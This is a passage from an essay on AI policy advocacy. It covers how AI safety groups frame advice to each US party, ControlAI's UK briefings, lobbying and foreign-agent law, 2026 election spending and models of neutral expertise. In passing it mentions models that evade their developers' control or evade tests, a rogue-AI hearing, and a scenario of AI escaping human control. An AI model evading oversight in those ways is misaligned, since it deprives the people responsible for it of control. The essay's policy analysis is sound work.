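The third explanation is that any issue becomes partisan once enough voters care about it. If so, the parties' voters should move apart as attention grows, regardless of who advised whom. Jacobson and colleagues found that early state AI laws were bipartisan at a time when few people were paying attention, which is consistent with this explanation. The ABC poll is also consistent with it, since Americans were about evenly split in April over which party they trusted more on AI, but by October Democrats led by 26% to 19%.

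That lead is small, though, and 49% trusted neither party. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a September poll had given Republicans a small edge on AI, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found the opposite, so neither party had a clear advantage. A stronger objection to this explanation is that the leaders split before their voters did, and that majorities in both parties still wanted more regulation after months of heavy coverage. Pollsters would need to repeat the same question about regulation over several years to show whether the gap is growing.

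Biden's presidency best explains why AI safety was first associated with Democrats. That association later returned in a hostile form, and deliberate labelling is the best explanation for the hostility. It probably returned when it did because the public had begun to pay attention, since Trump had little reason to campaign against AI safety while few voters had heard of it. So far the label seems to have influenced officials and Trump's firmest supporters more than Republicans in general.

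None of this shows whether Republican officials now avoid AI safety organisations because of their links to EA or because of the policies they recommend. If the links are the problem, an organisation with different funders could give the same advice and still get meetings, but not if the policies are the problem. Comparing how often Republican offices met organisations with and without EA links before and after September 2026 would help to settle this, but nobody has published such a count.

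## Should advisers fit their message to whoever governs?

After Donald Trump's re-election, many AI safety organisations that had lost touch with Republican offices tried to win them back by describing their proposals differently. By the spring of 2025, most AI policy proposals in Washington included a passage on how they would "beat China" or secure American leadership, according to Anton Leicht, now a fellow at the Carnegie think tank. Leicht argued in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (2025) that much of this was transparent opportunism and would hurt those making the proposals more than it helped them.

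### The case against opportunism

Leicht argues that just after an election is the worst time to adopt the winning party's language, because every other group is doing the same and officials know why. If an organisation that spent years recommending heavy regulation now calls a project "America First" merely because it takes place in the United States, officials will think it is insincere or doesn't understand what they believe. AI policy groups are especially likely to make this mistake because few of their staff have worked in party politics, so they have nobody whom Republicans trust to vouch for the change. Officials who considered the group fairly neutral experts then come to see it as another political operator.

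Fitting the message to the governing party makes the other party harder to reach. A governing party believes converts only if they have given something up, usually goodwill with its opponents. Leicht expected Democrats to build a technology policy in opposition to Trump's and to give groups identified with Republicans little say in it. He thought the most likely outcome was that opportunists would fail to change Republican policy but still sound Republican enough for Democrats to reject them.

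Over time, opportunism also narrows the ideas an organisation considers. Staff who judge every idea by whether the present Congress would accept it will discard some that a later Congress might have passed. They may also lend support to policies they oppose. In 2025 the administration scrapped Biden's limits on exporting computing power, which allowed large sales to the Middle East. It justified this with the same talk of winning a race that AI policy groups had been using for months. Leicht does not claim that the groups caused the decision.

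He accepts that some proposals fit the governing party. Groups that have long worried about Chinese competition or overregulation can say so to Republicans, and work on job losses suits a movement that promises to protect American workers. He sees no natural fit for friendlier treaties with China, cooperation with EU regulators or extensive oversight of AI companies. He thinks groups that work on these should rely on a reputation for independent expertise or help Democrats write their programme. He also concedes that readers could dismiss most of his argument if they expect AI to improve itself so fast that only the next few years matter. This exception is large because some people in AI safety organisations expect something close to that.

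### How the forecast fared

Leicht warned that Republicans might well lose the midterm elections, and in November 2026 they did. He also thought that groups known for expertise would be well placed if an outside event alerted officials. After the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI. Its witnesses included the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test models. An observer quoted by the blogger thezvi called the hearing "extremely bipartisan". But the senators also heard Daniel Kokotajlo, best known for a detailed scenario in which AI escapes human control, so groups that had stayed neutral were not the only ones to benefit.

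A reputation for expertise also gave less protection than Leicht suggested. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a hostile opinion piece from September 2026, accused the AI safety movement of presenting its members as "mere neutral experts" while they advanced a political project. Many critics on the right objected to the movement's funders and personal ties, which different wording could not have changed.

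There is little sign so far that Democrats have rejected groups for courting Republicans. Views on AI in Congress now largely follow party lines, according to NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, and most Democrats want more guardrails. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that Representative Ro Khanna called for a federal AI regulator in September and that House Democrats were considering a select committee on AI. Democrats did build a rival policy, as Leicht foresaw, but it called for more of what AI safety organisations recommend. Whether Democrats will reject groups that courted Republicans will be clearer once Democrats run the committees.

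What happened to the China argument supports Leicht more clearly. In September, a reporter asked Trump whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction. He said he was not, and that he worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI" (Sanger and Volz, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*). Trump would probably have said this anyway, but a group that had spent a year telling Republicans how its ideas would help to win the race was badly placed to answer him.

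Leicht's main claim is that organisations lose credibility with the party in power when they change their language to suit it. This remains untested, because nobody has compared how officials treated organisations that changed their language with how they treated those that did not.

### Shared goals, real and invented

Jess Whittlestone of the British think tank CLTR saw governments lose interest in AI safety soon after the Bletchley summit. Her *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* (2025) describes three ways organisations can respond. They can try to raise interest by making better arguments to officials or the public. They can accept the current level of interest and propose policies that reduce AI risk while serving a goal the government already has. Or they can prepare detailed proposals for when an incident changes minds. She would like the field to do all three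 at once, with different groups coordinating, because one organisation could hardly manage it alone.

Her second path resembles what Leicht criticises, but she says the policy must "genuinely" serve the other goal, and advisers should not "shoehorn in" safety measures under false pretences. Using AI to develop vaccines meets this condition because it would please a government that wants innovation and also reduce the danger from engineered pathogens. Leicht comes close to this view when he says that winning over the right depends more on changing a group's proposals than its wording.

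Events in 2026 supported her third path. When Coxon's warning alarmed Congress, Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were already writing a bill on catastrophic risks, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*. Klobuchar wanted it to require developers to test their models with government experts. Within days, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, cited the bill on television. But Hindustan Times reported little indication that Congress would pass a law, even with a draft ready.

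Whittlestone suggests two reasons why a government with no interest in AI safety might support the proposal to expand the state's capacity to test models. Testers can help officials spot new trends and uses of AI, and they can help a country defend itself against outside threats. An organisation might instead want a bigger budget for CAISI mainly because it fears that people will lose control of AI.

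The organisation could tell a Republican office worried about China, in a memo, that CAISI would find out how well Chinese models can break into American networks. It would add that the same staff could check whether a model evades its developers' control, and that this concern is why the organisation took up the subject. It could send the same memo to a Democratic office that distrusts AI companies, but open with checking the companies' claims. Both openings are true, and neither office would feel deceived if it saw the other's copy.

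The advisers would be dishonest if they promised in the memo that testing would speed up American companies while privately expecting delays, or if they presented the plan as a modest research budget while preparing to ask for a power to block releases the following year. The promise to the Democratic office would be false if the government meant to keep the test results secret. The advisers could check themselves by setting aside their own motive and asking whether better intelligence about Chinese models would be worth the money by itself. If they think it would not, they are using it as a pretext.

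Even a truthful framing can change the resulting policy. Legislators who fund testing as a defence against China may give the job to an intelligence agency, which would have little reason to study harm to consumers. But the framing can also prompt people to discuss safety when they otherwise would not. At a House hearing on competition with China, the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

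Who delivers the message also matters. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network warned lawmakers that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security concerns about AI, according to an article on Rep. Min's website. Beall is a former Pentagon official, so Republicans have less reason to suspect that he became concerned about national security only after the election.

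### Does plain speech work better?

Some people in the field think advisers already tailor their message too much, and avoid saying that AI could kill everyone because they want officials to keep inviting them. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, urges people in AI policy to say what they really believe, "loudly and often", in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argues that officials will treat a belief as shameful if advisers seem ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if advisers present the danger as obvious and serious.

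Soares's view is extreme. He said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he thinks the most likely outcome is the death of everyone on the planet. An adviser who puts the risk at 2% would follow his advice just as well by saying 2%. Some advisers who sound hesitant may simply be unsure, and nobody has counted how many hold back to protect their access.

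ControlAI, a British campaign group, has tried speaking plainly to legislators for longer than most. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with Parliament, gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff alone. She reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 42% of the briefings were for members of the House of Commons, 35% for the House of Lords and 22% for the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She asked the parliamentarians to sign a campaign statement. The first MPs and staffers to see it warned her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it.

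*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the total at 125 by 5 May 2026. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. A year earlier the rate was one in three, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025). The later meetings may have been with friendlier politicians, because existing supporters had begun to introduce colleagues.

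The climate group Zero Hour, one of eight other British campaigns that lgonza examined, took about five and a half years to recruit 246 parliamentarians. ControlAI recruited half as many in under a year and a half, with about three staff working on it. The post's two authors disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

García Martínez gives every party the same message, and found that a lawmaker's background affected a meeting more than their party did. She argues that an adviser who changes the message to please one side will lose people's trust once they compare what they were told. She recommends that advisers say how certain they are and admit when a question is outside their expertise. She began suggesting practical steps earlier in her briefings after a parliamentarian interrupted to ask, "what can I do about it?"

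García Martínez thinks she lacks the standing to declare on her own authority that AI could cause extinction. She shows parliamentarians a 2023 statement by scientists and the heads of AI companies, and lets them read the names. Her approach is gentler than ControlAI's, as the organisation describes it. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea says it gives its briefings "without mincing words". ControlAI's campaign statement also attributes the extinction warning to these experts. Its signatories agree that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would compromise national security, and they ask for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. ControlAI itself wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, so the 125 signatures are not endorsements of its policy.

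The signatures show that the staffers were wrong about the word "extinction", but they are weaker evidence of influence over the government. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted about one ministerial meeting for ControlAI and at least 530 for the AI industry, although ControlAI mainly sought out backbenchers and also briefed the prime minister's office. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a private member's bill against superintelligence that ControlAI drafted, but such bills very rarely become law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

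Soares used to struggle for lawmakers' attention in Washington. In September 2026 he had arranged to see one representative, but others kept stopping in. He told Matt Stieb of *Intelligencer*, whom thezvi quotes, that about six members came through, "frantically asking a bunch of questions" about how much time was left and what to do. According to thezvi, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already convinced Representative Greg Casar of the danger.

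Soares had been giving the same warning for years, even when few people wanted to hear it. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* observed that he was still on the subject after the public had moved on. Six months later he drew a crowd with the same argument, so the change in interest must have come mostly from events.

### The case for restraint

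Officials can do little with a warning that comes without advice. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not explained what anyone should do about the danger. The British parliamentarian had asked García Martínez the same question. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable. It is hard to see what evidence would show an official that an estimated 10% chance of extinction should have been 1%.

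Inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety giving the same odds for the company's next generation of aircraft. An adviser who quotes the figure to an aide without explaining how rough it is may be sincere and still mislead the aide.

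Advisers also fear losing access. An official who finds talk of extinction absurd may stop consulting the adviser on matters the adviser knows well, such as whether a test works. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Even the reports on Collin Burns's removal from CAISI attributed it to his past employer, not to anything he had said about extinction.

A failed forecast could do more lasting damage. If 2030 comes without the catastrophe that Coxon warned of, officials may also discount AI safety organisations' warnings about cyberattacks or bioweapons. Survival would not refute a 10% forecast, since it implies that people will most likely survive, but few officials will remember the odds. Nathan Lambert, a former researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, credits AI safety advocates with remarkable foresight about the technology, but he said in Reporter.gr's *Πόσο ρεαλιστικές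 είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια;* that being right about recent trends does not mean their more speculative predictions will come true.

Restraint can turn into concealment. If an aide asks about one definition in a testing bill, the adviser does not need to bring up extinction. But if the aide asks why the organisation cares about testing, leaving out its main reason is misleading and gives critics grounds to call its neutrality a disguise.

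### Too many causes at once

The crowded meetings of September 2026 are only limited evidence that candour works, because interest in AI was also rising for other reasons. García Martínez herself attributes some of her progress to sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis* adds protests against data centres. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that the alarm in Congress followed warnings from Anthropic insiders. Coxon spoke very plainly, which is consistent with Soares' argument. But he had also just given up a job at a leading AI company, which gave him a kind of credibility that a nonprofit adviser cannot bring to a meeting.

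ControlAI's 125 signatures are better evidence than Soares' meetings because ControlAI collected them before the Hugging Face incident. But nobody asked similar parliamentarians to support the same regulation without mentioning extinction, and more of them might have signed.

The more restrained advisers cannot prove that their approach works either. When CLTR briefed Downing Street in 2023, extinction was already in the headlines, so other people's candour may have helped CLTR get the meeting. Researchers could distinguish the effect of the message from that of the news by briefing randomly chosen offices with and without the extinction claim, much as Schiff and Schiff varied their emails to state legislators. They would learn most if they also ran the test in a month when AI was not in the news.

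## Can one organisation both campaign and advise?

ControlAI briefs British parliamentarians about AI and, at the same meetings, asks them to sign a campaign statement. A charity in Washington could do much the same, but tax law would limit its spending on lobbying and forbid it to help politicians win elections. Whether officials would keep trusting the charity depends a good deal on the kind of campaigning it does.

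### Charity law in the United States

In the United States, a 501(c)(3) body is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It may do no electoral work, and it may lobby only if lobbying is "no substantial part" of its activities. Chung (2025) notes in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a guide written for Congress, that this test has no clear threshold and depends on the facts of each case. A 501(c)(4) body is a nonprofit that may lobby without limit and may take part in elections as long as this is not its primary activity. Neither kind generally has to name its donors in public.

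A charity that wants more certainty can choose a formula instead. Under the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, guidance from the federal tax authority, the limit is a falling share of what the charity spends on its purposes in a year:

| Part of the year's spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Allowance for a charity that spends $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
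| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Everything above $1.5 million | 5% | $175,000 |
| Total | At most $1 million | $400,000 |

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) allows only a quarter of the allowance, $100,000 in this case, to go on appeals to the public. The allowance reaches its $1 million cap when a charity spends $17 million. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it may lose its tax exemption if it lobbies too much over four years. Chung cites an estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities have chosen the formula, so the vaguer test applies to most of them.

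For charities that do choose it, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* defines what counts as lobbying. A message to a legislator or an aide counts only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. An appeal to the public counts only if it also encourages people to act, for instance by giving a senator's telephone number. A briefing on how models evade tests would therefore not count if it took no view on a bill. A letter proposing detailed rules to an agency carrying out an existing law would not count either.

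The regulation also exempts "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". Under this exemption, a charity may argue for a bill if it gives the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. In one worked example, a report concluding that legislators must act promptly on pesticides qualifies because it also covers the advantages of pesticides and the cost of controlling them. A "fact sheet" that omits experiments supporting the other side does not qualify. Nor does a pair of television programmes, one for each side, if the charity shows one at eight on a Thursday evening and the other at seven on a Sunday morning.

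The exemption does not cover a report that tells readers to write to their senators. A charity can also lose the exemption for a report later, if it prepared the report mainly for a lobbying campaign and then mails it out with a request to contact legislators. Its recent spending on the report then counts as lobbying. The charity can avoid this by first distributing the report widely without the request.

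Another exemption covers technical advice, but only in reply to a written request from a legislature or one of its committees. If a senator's aide writes with a question and the charity's answer takes a view on a bill, the answer is lobbying unless it qualifies as nonpartisan analysis. An adviser who expects to criticise a bill could ask the committee to put its questions in writing, which would also leave a record of who wanted the advice.

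Under the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, a charity may not support or oppose any candidate, directly or indirectly, with any amount of money or in words. It may hold public forums and publish voter guides if they do not favour any candidate.

### Britain's rules

Charity law in England and Wales allows a charity to campaign for a change in the law if this supports its charitable purposes, and sets no percentage limit on the resources it may use to do so. According to the Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* (2022), a charity may even put all its resources into such campaigning for a time, but changing the law cannot be its purpose or its continuing and sole activity. The commission would refuse to register a group formed to oppose a new runway, for example, but would accept an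 environmental group that opposed government policy on airports as part of wider work. By the same reasoning, it would probably refuse a group that existed only to win a ban on superintelligence, but accept one that studied the risks of AI and recommended a ban.

British charities may not support a party or candidate either. The Charity Commission's *Political activity and campaigning by charities* also advises them to seek contact with all the major parties equally, because a charity that always deals with one may no longer look politically neutral. The passages of American tax law above give no such advice, but an AI safety organisation in Washington has the same reason to follow it.

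### A British adviser in Washington

Foreign organisations are also affected by the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in the United States. People who do political work there at the request or under the control of a foreign "principal" (a government, company or person) must register with the Justice Department and report what they do.

In November 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that this law applied to GovAI. *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) described his letter to the attorney general as a request for an investigation. In the letter itself (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz asked for documents but had already concluded that GovAI "should register". He pointed out that GovAI was based in Britain, that most of its officers and directors were foreign citizens,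 and that its American branch had only a "virtual office". It had commented on federal AI policy, lobbied in Washington and arranged a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

These facts show that GovAI was British and wanted to influence American policy. Neither was a secret, since Cruz took much of his evidence from GovAI's own annual report. The facts do not show that the British government directed GovAI, but a foreign principal need not be a government. According to the law firm Wiley's *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024), Cruz argued that foreigners controlled GovAI's American branch. He wrote that no exemption applied but discussed only the one for scholarship. Mondaq's *FARA And Nonprofits* describes another exemption, which historically let American nonprofits avoid registration if no foreign government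 or political party directed their work and the work was not meant to promote the interests of either. GovAI's American branch might have relied on it, though the Biden administration had begun to read it more narrowly.

GovAI told Reuters that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate if required (Coulter, 2024, *Senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence on AI policy*). None of these accounts records any action against GovAI. Lawyers writing on Mondaq say that such letters and hearings have had little or no visible effect on enforcement since 2016. But Mondaq's *FARA's Future* reports that the Justice Department was considering new rules in August 2026 and may enforce the law more.

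FARA counts almost any attempt to change US policy as political activity, including comments to an agency, which tax law does not treat as lobbying. A foreign adviser that stays out of every campaign can still face the accusation Cruz made. Its best protection is being able to show who directs and pays for its work.

### The election money of 2026

Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light regulation of AI, copied a plan from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC spent heavily in 2024 against candidates it considered hostile. Leading the Future raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (Pigman, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, 2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave it a combined $50 million (Reuters, *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*, 2026).

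Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, former members of Congress from opposite parties, founded Public First Action to oppose it. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), passes money to three political committees. Public First is nonpartisan, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values supports Republicans. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and had given at least $40 million by October. The company said it donated because "vast resources" had gone to groups that opposed efforts like this one, and few to groups on its own side.

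Anthropic gave Public First Action its first $20 million on the condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. But by the spring, Public First Action had sent at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Transformer concluded in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* that this money must have come from other donors, whom Public First Action would not name. Six people had also given to the super PACs directly under their own names, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 and called the arrangement "pretty standard".

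Not disclosing donors is standard, and Leading the Future's nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, doesn't disclose its donors either. But Leading the Future named everyone who paid for its super PAC, while Public First Action, which lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue, did not. Transformer's criticism deserves some weight because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it had little to gain from embarrassing the safety side. When an AI safety organisation asks AI companies for openness, an aide may well ask who paid for the advertisements in the last election.

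The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, a law that requires developers of advanced AI to publish their safety protocols and disclose breaches. Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate spent millions against him in a congressional primary, while Jobs and Democracy supported him. He lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start. Leicht observes that a charismatic advocate of AI safety could not win the seat even with $19 million behind him.

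Most of the money went to safe seats. By late September the two networks had spent $52.6 million on them, according to a New York Times analysis reported by Common Dreams. The four main AI super PACs had spent $28 million supporting 21 Democrats and nearly $19 million supporting 30 Republicans, and their candidates had almost always won.

Leading the Future did worse in November's close races. Its Republican affiliate spent over $2 million on Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost with 46.5% of the vote. It also spent more than $500,000 each on House candidates in North Carolina and Montana, who both lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Dozens of Leading the Future's safer candidates in both parties won. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to *AI super PACs’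 biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

That claims too much. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses midterm elections, and that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The money may even have helped the other side. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reported in late October that AI super PACs were changing tactics after a backlash from both parties.

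Advisers have to work with the legislators who remain, but Leicht writes that the spending led congressional leaders to encourage members to take no stand on AI, and led some candidates to avoid the subject. An adviser can do little for an office that has decided to take no position. Political backing is also a poor guide to what a legislator will do. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* lists Josh Gottheimer among the Democrats whom Leading the Future's affiliate endorsed, though it did not fund him. In November he introduced the bill for compulsory government review of advanced models.

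### The dispute over the Great American AI Act

In 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a nearly 300-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have created a federal version of the strongest state laws on advanced AI, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened and funded CAISI. In return it would have preempted many state laws on AI development, as the industry had long wanted.

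Several prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group connected with the Public First network, ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the ads left out what the draft would do for safety and focused on preemption, linking it to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ad ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

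The opponents had a serious case because states had already passed laws such as the RAISE Act, whereas the draft only offered federal rules that Congress might weaken before passing them. Once a federal law has overridden state laws, states cannot easily step in if Washington fails to enforce it. Public First Action says on its website that it "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate ...", which would allow it to accept preemption in exchange for good enough safeguards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has likewise called preemption "too blunt".

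They also had tactical reasons to wait. Leicht thinks the groups expected a better offer later, as more states passed laws and more voters came to care about AI. In 2025 they had allies in a coalition that ranged from labour unions and child safety groups to right-wing populists, which fought a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Most of its members would never have accepted preemption in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk, so a group that took the deal might have lost the allies it needed to turn a draft bill into law. The Democratic victory in November makes the groups' decision to wait look better, though Senate Republicans or Trump could still block a bill.

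Leicht, who liked the draft, grants that neither choice was unreasonable and doubts that the bill would have passed anyway. He objects to the lesson that other politicians will draw. A legislator who takes AI safety seriously, but disagrees with the main groups about preemption or copyright, has now seen a colleague offer a compromise and get attack advertisements in return, and may decide to stay away from the subject. No record exists of who dropped the idea of supporting the draft, so this is a guess, though a plausible one.

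ARI's decision to oppose the draft is easier to defend than its advertisements. An honest adviser could have told every office on the committee that the draft gave up too much, as long as it also said what the draft would gain. If Leicht describes them fairly, the advertisements left out the gains. An aide to Trahan who wanted to know how the draft's testing clauses would work would be unlikely to call ARI the following week, and might hesitate to call any organisation with the same allies.

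### Neutral, or partisan on both sides?

Some people in the field think AI safety groups and their staff should take public positions only on AI safety. They accept that AI safety is political, since it means regulating some of the world's richest companies, but they see no reason for a researcher who warns of extinction to comment on housing, immigration or the Middle East. In their view, such comments put off people who might have agreed about AI. The comments also make the warning less believable, because researchers who spend their time arguing about other issues seem less worried about extinction.

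They draw the lesson from climate change, which became a partisan issue even though saving the planet for one's children appeals to everybody. They argue that industries with money at stake worked to present it as a left-wing cause, and that activists helped those industries by taking up one left-wing cause after another.

An adviser gives up very little by following this advice, but can expect to gain less than its supporters hope. Trump's allies attacked AI safety in September 2026 over its funders and its links to effective altruism, and silence about housing would not have stopped them. The boundary of the subject is also hard to draw. Some in the field believe that AI is most likely to end in disaster by first giving a few people too much power, so they see corporate power as part of the same subject. A campaign group also needs allies, and ARI could hardly have kept unions and child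 safety groups in its coalition while declining to discuss jobs or children.

A different argument, from within effective altruism, is that the movement's habit of neutrality does harm. If nobody will discuss in public what a particular president or senator means for AI policy, organisations plan badly and newcomers conclude that politics does not matter. People who never work on campaigns also miss a common route to jobs in the next administration. On this view, the movement should copy corporations and the cryptocurrency industry by having committed Democrats and committed Republicans work within their own parties. Most of the community could stay nonpartisan while a few people did this.

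Public First Action's separate committees for each party resemble this model. Its advantage is that a Republican will listen to another Republican who wants the same judges and taxes. But it needs enough people in both parties, and effective altruism leans heavily left. It is also hard to sustain after an election. Public First celebrated the defeat of AI-backed candidates in November, most of whom were Republicans, which may have made it harder for its own Republican affiliate to build relationships within the party.

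A campaign needs people whom each party regards as its own, while an adviser who answers technical questions needs both parties to accept the same answer and has less use for a partisan identity. An organisation that endorses a candidate, as *Nature* did, can lose the other side's trust. Individual partisans on each side might keep that trust, since nobody expects them to be neutral, but the organisation that employs them both would not.

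### One organisation or several

An AI safety organisation that wants to influence both laws and elections can do both itself, set up a sister organisation with the same donors, or leave campaigning to people it has no ties with.

Doing everything in one organisation is cheap. It is also honest in one important respect, because everyone who meets ControlAI knows what it wants and nobody mistakes it for a neutral expert. The campaign's claims should be more accurate too, because the people who understand the models write them. But some findings will hurt the campaign. If a test shows that a much-feared model is fairly harmless, and a bill comes to a vote that month, the director running the campaign has to decide whether to publish the result. An official outside the organisation cannot know how often this has happened.

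A sister 501(c)(4) organisation solves the legal problem because it may campaign in ways a charity may not. It does much less for trust, as OpenAI found. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and OpenAI said so. Brockman still told colleagues in September that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and that he planned no further gifts. If a personal donation can embarrass one of the world's largest AI companies, a shared donor, director or office can embarrass a small think tank. Critics of AI safety already trace such links, and a difference in tax status is unlikely to stop them.

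Full separation would mean different donors, boards and staff, and freedom to disagree in public. Leicht wants many such groups, including some that appeal to free-market Republicans and others to left-wing populists. Opponents would then find it harder to attack "AI safety" as one body, and open disagreement would make the groups look less like a coordinated influence campaign. He admits that the groups would sometimes fight one another in Congress and that experienced political staff would not take orders from safety funders.

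The field is poorly placed to split campaigning and advising between separate organisations soon. Few people have both the knowledge and the standing in Washington, and so far much of the money has come from a few sources. Independent campaign groups can also close, as the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied in Washington for laws on advanced AI, did in 2025. An adviser that relies on others to campaign may therefore publish a careful report on testing and find nobody to push for a committee vote on it.

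That risk is a reason for advisers to do some lobbying. The law allows this, and they can do it without losing much trust if they recommend a bill, explain its drawbacks in the same document and say openly that they are lobbying. But an organisation that wants to be consulted whichever party is in power should not back or attack election candidates, and should not share its leaders or its main donor with a group that does. Most AI safety organisations will find the second condition much harder to meet, because a donor rich enough to support them is also free to spend on elections.

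## How can an organisation let others check its impartiality?

An official can find out whether an adviser takes company money or endorses candidates, but will find it harder to tell whether the adviser weighed the evidence fairly, because most of that work happens in drafts and meetings that outsiders never see. Governments have faced the same problem with their own experts. Two offices of the US Congress tried similar solutions, with very different results.

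### Bodies built to be neutral

The Office of Technology Assessment had a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties in each chamber, so neither party could approve anything on its own. Its reports usually set out several options for Congress, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and left the choice to Congress.

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber explains this restraint as a strategy for survival. In the office's early years, some Republicans suspected it of serving its first chairman, the Democratic senator Edward Kennedy. It also answered to many committees with conflicting aims, so it could lose one faction's support if a report took another's side. A president's advisers answer to one person and gain more from loyalty. If Bimber is right, experts stay neutral when they depend on several people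 who disagree. An AI safety organisation with one main donor and most of its friends in one party faces much less pressure to stay neutral.

Republicans won Congress in 1994 on a promise to shrink government, and in September 1995 they closed the Office of Technology Assessment despite its neutrality, saving about $22 million a year. Some conservatives still resented its sceptical reports on missile defence, but other Republicans, such as Representative Amo Houghton, fought to keep it. Its studies often took more than a year and mainly served committees, so most members of Congress could manage without them.

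The Congressional Budget Office, created in 1974, makes no policy recommendations. Neither did the Office of Technology Assessment, which Republicans in Congress closed in autumn 1995. Congress kept the budget office, which must by law estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a committee approves. That same autumn, Republicans were demanding that President Clinton balance the budget according to the budget office's figures. They needed a neutral source of figures for that dispute, whereas Congress could always legislate without a study of technology. The budget office also makes its errors easy to find by publishing comparisons of its past economic forecasts with what happened and with the forecasts of the White House and private economists.

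The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a rule that its reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Its writers may describe how a carbon tax would affect emissions and prices, but may not tell governments to adopt one. The *International AI Safety Report* follows a similar rule.

A private nonprofit can copy the list of options, the rule against prescribing and the published record of forecasts. It can also appoint equal numbers of former legislators from both parties to its board, though their approval would not commit either party. But it cannot give itself the budget office's place in the legislative process or make a committee chair ask for its work. A neutral nonprofit therefore risks ending up somewhat like the technology office, which people respected but did not need.

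### Practices that leave a record

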